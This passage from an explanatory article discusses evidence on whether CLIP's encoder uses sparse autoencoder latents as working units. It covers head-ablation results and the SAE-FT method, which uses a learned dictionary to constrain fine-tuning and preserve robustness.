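This is the strongest evidence here that CLIP's encoder has a separable internal process for one kind of content. But Liu and colleagues tested the effect of a set of heads, and used the latents only to find them. Blocking a head removes everything it takes from the image, including anything unrelated to text, so the experiment doesn't show that a single latent, such as one for the written word "goose", has an effect of its own.

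### Using latents to guide fine-tuning

*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* uses latents in a different way, to control how the encoder changes during further training. Fine-tuning CLIP on labeled images improves accuracy on similar images but often reduces it on unfamiliar ones. To see what changes, the researchers trained an autoencoder on the original encoder's output and applied it, unchanged, to fine-tuned versions:

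| Encoder | Variance unexplained | Original latents still active |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 22% | 100% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 128% | 19% |
| Average of original and fine-tuned weights | 65% | 43% |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on any change in the output | 23% | 67% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the old dictionary reconstructed the output worse than using no dictionary. The paper interprets the loss of 81% of the latents as concepts being erased. That may be too strong, because the encoder could still represent a concept in a direction that the old autoencoder doesn't detect. Either way, an ablation worked out for one version of CLIP may fail after fine-tuning, and the dictionary needs retraining.

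The proposed method, SAE-FT, adds two penalties to the usual training loss. If Δz is the change in an image's output vector and Δw the change in its latents, the first penalty is

‖Δz − CΔw‖²

which discourages changes that the dictionary can't describe. The second penalizes any latent that becomes active for an image although it was inactive in the original model. The autoencoder always keeps the same number of latents active, so training has to work mainly by adjusting the strengths of the existing ones. To recognize a fire truck, for instance, the encoder could strengthen "ladder" and weaken "red paint", which the truck shares with many other vehicles.

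SAE-FT matched or exceeded the best earlier methods on ImageNet and on altered versions of it. A learned dictionary can therefore be useful for controlling an encoder, but this result is only indirect evidence that the latents are the units the encoder works with. According to the paper, the simple penalty on any change, which uses no dictionary, already recovers most of the robustness. Repeating the training with a random dictionary of the same size would show how much of the remaining benefit depends on the learned directions.
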